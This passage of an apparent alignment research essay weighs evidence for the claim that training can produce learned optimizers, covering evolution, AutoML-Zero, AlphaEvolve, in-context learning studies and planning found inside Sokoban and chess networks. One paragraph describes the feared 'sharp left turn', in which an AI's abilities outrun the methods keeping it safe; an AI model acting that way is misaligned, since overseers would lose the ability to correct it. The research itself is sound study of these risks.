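| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | About 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network scores about 10% on either task. The method also worked on the video game BeamRider, where a network compressed about 3,500-fold still played well from the start.

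Compression sometimes improved behaviour too. Shuvaev and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated cheetah run. Ordinary networks often learned strange gaits, such as tumbling or sliding on their backs, while those rebuilt from a genome 4.9 times smaller ran normally. When gravity went up by half, the compressed networks adapted faster because they had no strange gaits to unlearn. Results on new tasks depended on what the network had learned before. Compressed features from photographs helped networks recognize house numbers, but a network compressed for digits learned to recognize clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch.

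On the original photograph task, the compressed networks started at a higher level but improved at the usual rate. One would expect this from compact heuristics, and none of the networks had to search to classify a picture. But learners had little chance to appear in the experiment, because Shuvaev and colleagues optimized for how well the networks performed before learning and supplied the learning method themselves. They also let each generation inherit what the last had learned, which genes don't allow. Their results show that severe compression can leave good heuristics intact, but not what it would produce if the task rewarded learning or planning.

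### Most organisms do without planning

Planners are a tiny minority of the individual organisms that natural selection has produced. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites estimates of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms) and 10^19 insects. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 humans, so insects outnumbered them by about a trillion to one. Bacteria have no neurons, though they have been under selection for as long as our ancestors have.

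Natural selection was a strong enough search over a rich enough program space to produce humans, yet almost everything it produces works by fixed rules and simple feedback. This counts against any version of the claim that requires only strong search and a rich program space. It doesn't count against the version that also requires varied tasks, since a bacterium in a stable niche has little to plan for. But that version depends on how varied a lineage's tasks are, which is hard to measure without looking at whether the lineage ended up planning.

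Selection also favors planning only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence can increase energy use and slow maturation, and that it is less useful in deadly environments, where animals seldom live long enough to benefit. Much of selection's power goes into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. A lineage can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves.

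Developers who train an AI system on difficult problems avoid many of these obstacles. They can reward problem-solving directly and supply a graded series of tasks. But natural selection had enormous resources. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, compared with 10^16 for the fastest supercomputer of the time. They thought a better-designed search could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but they could not say how many.

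### Could humans have been a fluke?

Human-level planning arose once on Earth, but it is difficult to infer much from that. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a world in which evolution reaches human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Anyone who wondered how often such intelligence evolves would still find that it had evolved on their own planet, because the other planets would have nobody able to ask.

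How to correct for this depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose ten people are created if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, you also count your existence as evidence for possibilities with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the room number, and the two equally likely afterwards.

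Under the second assumption, the human example is very strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it does, there should be vastly more observers like us, so our existence favors easy evolution by a factor of up to 10^1000, which would overwhelm almost any evidence against it. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from such thin premises. Under the first assumption alone, our existence is equally likely whether or not intelligence evolves easily, so evidence on that question has to come from elsewhere.

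Other clever animals are one source of evidence about how readily evolution produces intelligence, because our being here to ask the question does not depend on their being clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago. Betty, a captive crow, bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

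These cases make it less likely that evolving a crow's brain from the first nervous systems took extraordinary luck. But these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons evolved only once. Shulman lists three possibilities in a set of slides: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between a crow or a chimpanzee and a human, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible kind of brain.

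Learned optimizers are also hard to identify from behaviour, because clever behaviour can have a simpler explanation than search. Biologists later watched wild-caught crows of Betty's species bend twigs as they made tools, so her hook may have come more from an existing habit than from a plan. Studies of the brain provide better evidence. Mugan and MacIver note that planning in birds depends on counterparts of the two brain regions that mammals use for it, although bird and mammal brains have different architectures. This suggests that natural selection produced planning twice, either independently or by building on older brain structures that both groups inherited.

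The timing of human evolution provides more evidence. Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson analysed the case where intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would typically take longer than the whole period in which a planet is habitable. On the rare planets where every step succeeds in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over that period, even if some are much harder than others. On such planets, the chance that all n steps are finished by four-fifths of the way through the habitable period, which is about when humans appeared on Earth, is 0.8^n. This is 21% for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred. A long chain of lucky accidents is therefore very unlikely, and Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step separates us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. The model still allows for a few steps of almost any difficulty, and one of them could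 be the step to human-level planning.

### Evolution selected a way of learning

Another objection, made by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), is that the analogy compares the wrong things. He argued that the genome corresponds to the code of a machine-learning program and that what happens during a person's lifetime corresponds to training. Natural selection would then correspond to an automated search over learning algorithms. Byrnes expected people to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they generally do now, and to leave at most the details to such a search. The search takes a lot of computation, because testing a single candidate may require a whole lifetime of learning.

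Quintin Pope made a related objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outrun the methods that kept it safe. Pope argued that natural selection could shape a brain's learning process and sources of reward but couldn't write knowledge into its connections, so almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Gradient descent changes the weights directly and keeps the result, so AI training doesn't have the same gap between a slow outer process and a fast inner one.

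Pope attributed the sudden rise in human abilities to culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned. If that is right, individual planning explains less of the rise than the usual illustration suggests. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon make bitter manioc safe to eat. They scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days, which removes the cyanide. They need not know why this works, and nobody had to plan the whole procedure, since it could accumulate as people copied the families who stayed healthy. The computers that Hubinger and colleagues mentioned also depend on centuries of other people's results, although it is hard to see how anyone could design one without comparing options.

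Zador's essay partly answers Byrnes and Pope. An artificial network usually starts from random weights, so its training has to supply what animals get from evolution as well as what they learn. Zador therefore thought "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". On this view, training doesn't exactly match either evolution or lifetime learning, and natural selection remains relevant to part of what gradient descent does. A second reply is that gradient descent can also select a learner. Some trained networks improve from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed, so a learning algorithm can form inside a network even when people wrote the outer one by hand.

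The objections weaken the inference about aims more than the existence proof. Suppose natural selection produced only a learning process. If that process tries out changes to the brain and keeps those that bring more reward, it searches by an internal criterion and is therefore an optimizer by the 2019 definition. Natural selection would still have produced an optimizer, but one that learns and may or may not go on to plan.

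Byrnes suggests treating lifetime learning as the base optimizer instead. Studying animals can't tell us whether such learning can produce a planner from a brain that doesn't already contain one, because animals aren't born with blank brains. Young rats begin to form an internal map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. They learn the particular map, but the tendency to make maps is inborn, and the planning system depends on the same part of the brain. An adult rat's ability to plan a route therefore comes from both lifetime learning and evolution, which nobody can rerun.

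## Experiments in which a search could find a learning program

Researchers can run a search similar to natural selection on a computer and repeat it with different tasks, which they can't do with natural selection itself. They can choose the program space and the scoring rule, vary the number of tasks, and examine the program the search returns. Most of these experiments study learning rather than planning, because it is easy to set up a choice between storing answers and working them out from examples. The 2019 toy model describes much the same choice, between tuned responses and computation at run time.

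### Evolving a learning algorithm

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used simulated evolution to write whole machine-learning algorithms out of basic mathematics. Each program was a list of instructions such as "multiply a scalar with a vector". The 65 allowed operations were all typical of high-school mathematics, and they included no derivatives and nothing specific to machine learning.

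Each program had three parts: Setup, which ran once at the start; Predict, which took an example's input and produced an answer; and Learn, which ran after each training example and had access to the correct answer. The evaluation then ran Predict alone on new examples and scored the program by its error on them. The base optimizer kept a population of programs. In each cycle it deleted the oldest program, picked a few others at random, and copied the best of them, usually with a random change.

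In one experiment by Real and colleagues, small neural networks with random weights, called teachers, supplied the correct answers. When the search used a single teacher, evolution found the teacher's formula and wrote its weights into the program, but with 100 teachers that had different weights, it produced a program that learns the weights. This program measures the error in each prediction, calculates how the weights contributed to it, and adjusts them to reduce it. Evolution had rediscovered gradient descent with backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks.

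The evolved program is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, which includes gradient descent, and its code calculates the error explicitly. It also fits the compression argument well, because it has 14 instructions. Each teacher has 72 weights, so a program that stored all 100 teachers would need 7,200 numbers and a way to identify the current teacher.

But Real and colleagues made this search easier by allowing only the operations that a two-layer neural network needs and fixing the length of each part to match a known solution. They removed these restrictions in a second set of experiments, which started from empty programs and used pairs of categories from two collections of small images. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs that the search had not used. The best one reached 84.1% accuracy on the final test with full-sized images,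 compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a simpler linear method. It used several techniques that human researchers had also invented, such as adding noise to the inputs and rescaling each adjustment to a standard size.

These results also bear on whether a search can reach an optimizer through small improvements. Even with the restrictions, only about one random program in ten million did better than a standard method at fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolution found such programs five times as efficiently as random sampling. On the teacher networks, which are harder to imitate, random sampling found nothing. Real and colleagues attributed evolution's advantage to intermediate discoveries that already improved the score and could be built on. The parts of a learning algorithm therefore seem to be useful on their own, at least in this program space.

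Evolution also fitted the learning method to the conditions of the search. Some runs started from a working neural network. When programs in these runs had only a short time to train, all 30 runs produced a method that makes smaller and smaller adjustments as training goes on. With ten times as much training, only 3 of 30 did. Sometimes the fit was accidental. A program might calculate its learning rate, the size of its adjustments, from an unrelated quantity that happened to have a good value on the search tasks but not on others.

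The main limitation is that the task was itself to learn. The evaluation gave each program labelled examples and a place to put a learning rule, then tested it on new examples. With 100 different teachers, a program that didn't learn could not do well, because it would give the same answers on every teacher's task. With one teacher, programs had the same place for a learning rule, but evolution stored the weights instead, so the format alone did not produce a learner. We still can't tell from this experiment how often a learner would appear in a task that people had not designed around learning.

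### Search programs made to order

Later systems replaced random changes to the code with suggestions from a large language model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google DeepMind built. A user supplies a starting program and a way of scoring programs. The language model receives earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes, and the system keeps the promising results to build on in the next round.

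Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object with some extreme property, such as a very dense packing of shapes. It matched the best known object in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the evolved programs were themselves searches that had a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. Programs that were good at fine adjustments later replaced those that were good at large early improvements.

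A program that generates candidate packings and keeps the densest is an optimizer, but the researchers had asked for one. Novikov and colleagues explain that a user can have AlphaEvolve evolve the object itself, a program that constructs the object directly, or a program that searches for it, and they chose the last option for these problems. In their best-known result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, the starting program already contained a standard gradient-based search, and AlphaEvolve improved it.

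The language model is a further complication. It was trained on human-written code, which includes many search algorithms, so it can suggest one without having to discover it. AutoML-Zero changed programs at random, without drawing on existing code.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, usually in "search mode", which asks for a program that searches for a mathematical object. They reported much better results this way than from asking for the object directly. This is evidence that search programs score well on such problems, but not that evolution would have produced them unprompted.

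Their explanation fits the premise that optimization can happen in either the base optimizer or the program. A call to a language model takes a lot of time and compute, but if one call produces a search program, that program can quickly test millions of candidates, which amounts to about 20 bits of selection. In the toy model, search becomes worthwhile because there are many task instances, but here it is worthwhile even for one, because each step of the base optimizer takes so much more time and compute than running the program.

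Georgiev and colleagues also used a "generalizer mode", in which a program was scored on its performance across many sizes of the same problem. In the examples they describe in detail, evolution found explicit constructions, although the simplest version of the diversity argument would lead us to expect programs to search more when there are more instances. One problem is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a number system with p elements. In three dimensions, for a large class of primes p, AlphaEvolve found a formula that lists the points of a set slightly smaller than the best known one.

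One would expect this if the sizes share a pattern. A formula that works for every prime is short and quick to run, whereas a search would have to start again for each prime and would take longer as the primes grew. Novikov and colleagues similarly hypothesized that programs that construct an object directly work better when the solution is highly symmetric, and that searches work better when it isn't. But the two modes differed in the request as well as the scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

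Users influenced the results in other ways too. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve did much better as soon as Georgiev and colleagues told it that a better construction existed. They also found that experts in a problem always got better results than other users. Georgiev's team usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

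It is also unclear how much of the improvement in such systems comes from new algorithms. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 121 recorded runs of four similar systems on 16 problems, using a language model to classify every change to the code. The most common change was an adjustment to a numerical setting. Changes to a program's overall design were more likely than other changes to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

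Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and used an ordinary tuning method to adjust only their numerical settings, with 24 trials for each program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. Tuning could therefore have produced much of the later progress on these problems. Their categories don't record whether a program searches, so the study doesn't show how often evolution introduced a search that the starting program lacked.

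### Learning from examples in the input

Neural networks allow a cleaner experiment because researchers can train the same network on different numbers of tasks without specifying what kind of program it should learn. Many such experiments study *in-context learning*, in which a trained network uses examples in its input to get better at a task while its weights stay fixed.

Suppose each task has a hidden number, and the network has to multiply by it. The input contains two slightly noisy examples, in which 1 becomes 3.1 and 2 becomes 6.0, followed by a 4 for the network to multiply. A person would guess that the hidden number is about 3 and answer 12.

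A network could arrive at an answer in two ways. Suppose the hidden number was always 2 or 5 in training. The network could store both numbers and check which one fits the examples better. Multiplying by 2 misses the examples by 1.1 and 2.0, while multiplying by 5 misses them by 1.9 and 4.0, so the network picks 2 and answers 8. It could instead calculate a number from the examples. Ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples with a slight pull towards zero, gives 2.88, so the network answers 11.5.

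Ridge regression, the second method, does much better here because 3 was not among the training tasks, but it does slightly worse on the training tasks. If the hidden number is 2 and the examples are 2.1 and 4.0, the network with stored numbers answers exactly 8, while ridge regression answers 7.7. The base objective rewards performance on the training tasks, so it favours stored numbers. If training returns the general method anyway, something other than the score must have favoured it.

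### How many tasks it takes

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed up the pixels of every image in the same random way and reassigned the labels, so that a 3 might count as a 7. Knowing what digits normally look like was therefore little help. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, to read a series of labelled images and label the next one.

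With few tasks, the network memorized them and did not improve as it was given more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was in, but it could not do a new one. With at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks, a large enough network could learn tasks that were not in its training data. It could also learn from other collections of images. This table shows its accuracy after 99 labelled examples. Each collection has ten categories, so guessing would give about 10%.

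| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Colour photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on digit tasks | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Gradient descent, one example at a time | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% | 10.2% |
| LSTM trained on digit tasks | 25.4% | 28.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |

The transformer was trained only on digits, yet it learned to label clothing faster than gradient descent did. None of these methods learned to label photographs or house numbers well from 99 examples.

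The LSTM, an older type of network, has to use a small memory to carry forward everything it has read. When Kirsch and colleagues compared several types of network with different amounts of memory, memory size was a much better predictor of how well they learned than the number of weights. This supports the 2019 suggestion that memory makes learned optimizers more likely, at least where the memory is used to store intermediate results.

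*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studied a larger version of the hidden-number example. Each task had eight hidden numbers, and the network was given up to 16 noisy examples. With this design, one can calculate the best possible predictions for a network prepared only for the training tasks and for one prepared for any task, so Raventós and colleagues could see which of the two a trained transformer resembled.

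With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the ideal memorizer. It was nearly perfect on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than a memorizer could. To find where one method takes over from the other, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more examples of each task without adding tasks. The extra examples made the network more like the memorizer below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and more like ridge regression above it.

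The networks above the threshold would have had lower training error if they had memorized, as in the example with two hidden numbers, but training produced the more general method. This is evidence for a bias towards general procedures, since minimizing training error can't explain the result.

The threshold was higher when the tasks had more hidden numbers. For a smaller transformer, it was about 2^11.5, or roughly 2,900 tasks. Adding layers or widening the network raised it, presumably because a larger network can memorize more.

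In the handwritten-digit experiment, by contrast, larger networks were more likely to learn in general. Hubinger and colleagues had expected both effects, because a larger network can represent more kinds of procedure but is also under less pressure to compress. The smallest networks in the digit experiment apparently could not represent a general learner at all. Both transformers in the regression experiment could, so extra size mainly helped them memorize.

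### Getting stuck before learning

More variety in the training tasks can also make a general learner harder to reach. Kirsch and colleagues found that training often made almost no progress for a long time, in one case about 35,000 steps, before the error suddenly dropped. This period lasted longer when there were more tasks. Some networks trained on very many tasks had still learned almost nothing when they stopped training at 50,000 steps.

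They reduced the delay by using more tasks in each training step, which gives a more reliable direction for improvement. Another remedy was to make the tasks less varied by using the same assignment of labels in part of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize. The delay then disappeared, and the network went smoothly from memorizing to general learning.

This is similar to the stepping stones in AutoML-Zero. A general learner may be the best program for a varied set of tasks, but gradient descent can reach it more easily if a partial solution already improves the score. The toy model leaves out this effect because it assumes that finding a search program takes the same amount of work regardless of the number of tasks. Kirsch and colleagues thought that many natural datasets, including human language, might contain easy parts that help in the same way.

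### A learner need not search

An in-context learner is not necessarily a learned optimizer. Ridge regression finds the numbers that minimize a combination of error and size, but a formula gives those numbers directly. In the one-number example, the formula multiplies each input by its output, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared inputs plus a small constant. A network that uses this formula compares no candidates, like the circuit that finds the lowest point of a parabola with one division.

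A network could also improve its estimate step by step, checking the error each time, which would be a search by an explicit criterion. Both networks could give the same predictions, and the regression experiment compares only predictions, so telling them apart requires evidence about how transformers learn internally. The digit experiment has the same limitation. Its network might be comparing the new image with earlier ones and copying the label of the nearest match.

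These learners also have very little to plan, because their predictions don't affect the next example and no sequence of choices leads towards a goal. The evolved programs in AutoML-Zero are similarly limited. They search over their own weights for a small prediction error and represent nothing beyond the data. So the experiments support a fairly specific part of the general claim, which is that variety can make a base optimizer return a program that does more of its work at run time. In AutoML-Zero, this program is an optimizer in the strict sense. A test of planning would need tasks in which actions affect what happens next, and a way to tell a planner from a large collection of heuristics.

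### Accuracy against complexity

The compression argument predicts when general learning should replace memorizing. Suppose a base optimizer minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down a program and correct its predictions on the training data. It will then choose a longer program only if that program saves more bits in corrections than it adds in length.

A program that memorizes its training tasks gets longer with each task, but a general method doesn't. In an example with invented numbers, each stored task takes 100 bits and the general method takes 10,000. The memorizer predicts the training tasks a little better, so it saves a fraction of a bit on every training sequence. The saving per sequence shrinks as tasks are added, because a memorizer with enough stored tasks makes nearly the same predictions as the general method.

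| Training tasks | Length of memorizer | Saving per sequence | When the memorizer becomes better overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 bits | 0.5 bits | At once |
| 1,000 | 100,000 bits | 0.1 bits | After 900,000 sequences |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 0.05 bits | After about 20 million sequences |

A network trained on five million sequences should therefore end up memorizing the tasks if there are 1,000 of them, but using the general method if there are 10,000. With 1,000 tasks, it should start with the general method and switch to memorizing later. A stronger penalty on complexity should favour the general method, and anything that makes tasks easier to store should favour memorizing.

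Several results from Raventós and colleagues fit these predictions. *Weight decay*, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, substantially lowered the number of tasks needed for general learning. Larger networks, which can presumably store tasks more easily, needed more tasks. When small transformers were trained on up to 1,024 tasks, their predictions first moved towards ridge regression and later moved away from it. This reversal came later when there were more tasks.

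The timing fits less well. The time of the turning point grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the tasks only doubled the time. If every stored task takes the same number of bits, quadrupling an already large number of tasks should multiply the time by at least four. The network may store tasks more efficiently than that, for example by using features the tasks share.

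The simple trade-off has more difficulty explaining the results above the threshold. As long as the number of tasks is finite, memorizing them saves something on every sequence, so enough training should make it worthwhile. But above the threshold, more training moved the networks closer to ridge regression, and the small ones showed no sign of reversing after two million steps. The switch might come much later, or gradient descent might be unable to move from the general method to memorizing so many tasks. Either way, the trade-off does not explain why the threshold is so sharp.

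Weight decay is also an imperfect test of compression because, as Vendrov's argument about norms implies, a network with small weights does not necessarily have a short description. The results show that pressure towards some kind of simplicity favours general learning here. It is reasonable to see this as support for the compression argument, but the results don't show that gradient descent favours simplicity as measured in bits of code.

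### When the general learner fades

Further training can remove a general learner, and this finding is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data where a network could get the right answer either from the examples in its input (in-context learning) or from information stored in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, but as training continued it often disappeared and the networks relied on their weights instead. The training error fell throughout, so the networks were not getting worse at the task. The loss of in-context learning occurred in networks of several sizes and on several datasets.

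The trade-off predicts this for a fixed set of tasks. A general method is useful early, when the network has stored few answers. Later, the stored answers can replace it if they are even slightly more accurate. Similarly, in the Baldwin effect in biology, an inborn response eventually replaces a learned one.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on how quickly a network can acquire each method. In its mathematical model, the two methods both compete and help each other during training. In-context learning appears first because it develops faster. A method that uses the network's weights later replaces it because the data favor that method in the long run.

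This account led to an experiment that removed the long-run preference. In-context learning persisted when the item that the network had to label was identical to one of the labelled examples in its input. A plausible reason is that stored knowledge helps less in this case, because the network can find the identical example and copy its label. Knowing how items of a type vary is more useful when the new item only shares a type with an earlier example.

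Fading shows that a longer search does not always make a learned optimizer more likely. If the tasks stay the same, a base optimizer with more time may replace a general procedure with stored answers to those tasks, as can happen in the toy model when tuning takes little enough search. The effect should be weaker when training keeps supplying new tasks, because the network can't store their answers in advance. In the regression experiment, small networks trained on more than their threshold of roughly 2,900 tasks developed in much the same way as one given a new task every time.

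## Planning found inside trained networks

In puzzles and board games, unlike in the in-context learning experiments, every move changes what comes next. Researchers have trained networks to play such games without giving them a search routine, then looked for one in the networks' internal activity. The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

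### An agent that gains from waiting

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a Sokoban agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The agent was *model-free*, meaning nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a planning algorithm. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Three layers update this memory using each square's neighbours, and the stack runs three times before every move with the same weights. Both the memory and the repetition should make a learned search easier.

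After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. Three networks designed to imitate planning algorithms solved between 56% and 84%. But an ordinary deep network without memory solved 96%, so a high score alone doesn't show that a network plans.

A better test is whether extra time improves the agent's play. A search can use the time to go deeper, but a network that maps each position straight to a move should gain nothing from it. When Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

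Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the full network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. The larger network therefore relied less on memorization, as in the handwritten-digit experiment. Agents trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. The researchers thought that a larger set gives the agent a natural progression from easy levels to hard ones. If so, variety made a good program easier to reach here, although it caused long delays in the digit experiment.

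On the hardest levels, a larger network from the same family solved 80% in less than 48 minutes of computing. A hand-coded tree search guided by a small network solved 94% but took ten hours. Whatever the trained network does, it uses much less computing time than a thorough search and is somewhat less reliable.

A later replication, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), measured how much waiting helped the network at different points in training. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, presumably because the network had learned to solve medium levels without the extra time.

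### Reading the agent's plan

Even a network that doesn't plan could benefit from extra time, for example by running a large set of heuristics more thoroughly. So in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside an agent of the same design. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

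To find plans, they used *linear probes*, simple formulas trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square and had only 160 adjustable weights, so it could hardly compute a solution itself. Similar probes that read the board directly did far worse.

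The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the arrows first trace an obvious route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the arrows became steadily better at predicting the agent's later moves.

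A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's memory so that the squares on the short route read "never" and one square pointed towards the long route. The agent had to work out the rest of the long route itself. The table shows how often it solved the level by the long route, compared with how often it did so after changes of similar size based on random probes.

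| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore acts on the plans that the probes read. This also fits how the network changed during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of it every million steps for the first 50 million, and the copies with more readable plans also solved more levels when made to wait.

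### How the network builds and drops a plan

These results show that the network contains plans, but only suggest how it makes them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of the mechanism to individual weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. The researchers labelled 59 of these *path channels*. A typical path channel stands for a single direction, so a high value at a square in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

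Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

The network builds a route in the path channels using small filters, which calculate a new value for each square from the values around it:

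1. Filters that read the board put high values next to boxes, targets and the agent, which start short pieces of route.
2. Other filters extend each piece by a square or so at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these back along a route that has run into an obstacle, which erases its last few squares and lets another route grow.
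4. If two routes would push a box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other at that square until only the stronger is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated the last step in a level with two equally good routes, one down and then right, the other right and then down. Both routes had similar strength at first, but the slightly stronger one took over within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

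The plan can also represent the order of events. When two boxes need to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, the network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first box has passed. The agent often pauses for a few steps before acting, and its plan changes faster during those pauses, so it seems to pause when it needs more time to plan.

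This is a compact, general routine of the kind that the compression argument predicts. The network stores each filter once and applies it to every square in every round. Although the agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues made the extension filters 1.4 times stronger. But the routine is compact and general partly because the network's designers chose a design that applies the same filters everywhere, so gradient descent only had to find filters that work.

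### Does the Sokoban agent count as an optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that a learned optimizer can exist in an agent that acts in an environment. The optimizer's options are pieces of route, and the values in the network's path channels work like a score. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles contribute negative ones. When two routes conflict, the network selects the one with the higher value.

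If two routes both work, the network generally takes whichever connects a box to a target first, rather than building complete plans and rating each one. This is usually the shorter route, because all routes grow at about the same speed, but nothing in the path channels measures length. So although the training reward penalised every step, the network favours short routes because of how it searches, not because it represents shortness as a goal.

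The Sokoban network represents where the targets are, explores several ways to reach them, and drops those that fail. On a strict reading of the 2019 definition, this might not count as optimization because it isn't a search for a high score. The same objection applies to the simple map reader that spreads out through a maze, which keeps the first route to reach the goal without rating any routes. If that program is an optimizer, there is a good case that the Sokoban network is one too.

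The finding shows that planning can be learned by a small network that is trained on one kind of puzzle and has a memory shaped like the puzzle's board. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified version of Pac-Man. They said it was still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

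### Strong chess from a single evaluation

Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn to search to play chess well. This prediction can be tested because Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network that plays well, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from ten million human games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers to predict the estimates.

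The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorizing positions can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data. The next table compares the transformer with other programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. Leela normally combines a tree search with a *policy network* that suggests moves. The tournament ratings come from games between programs, so they can't be compared with ratings from games against people.

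| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
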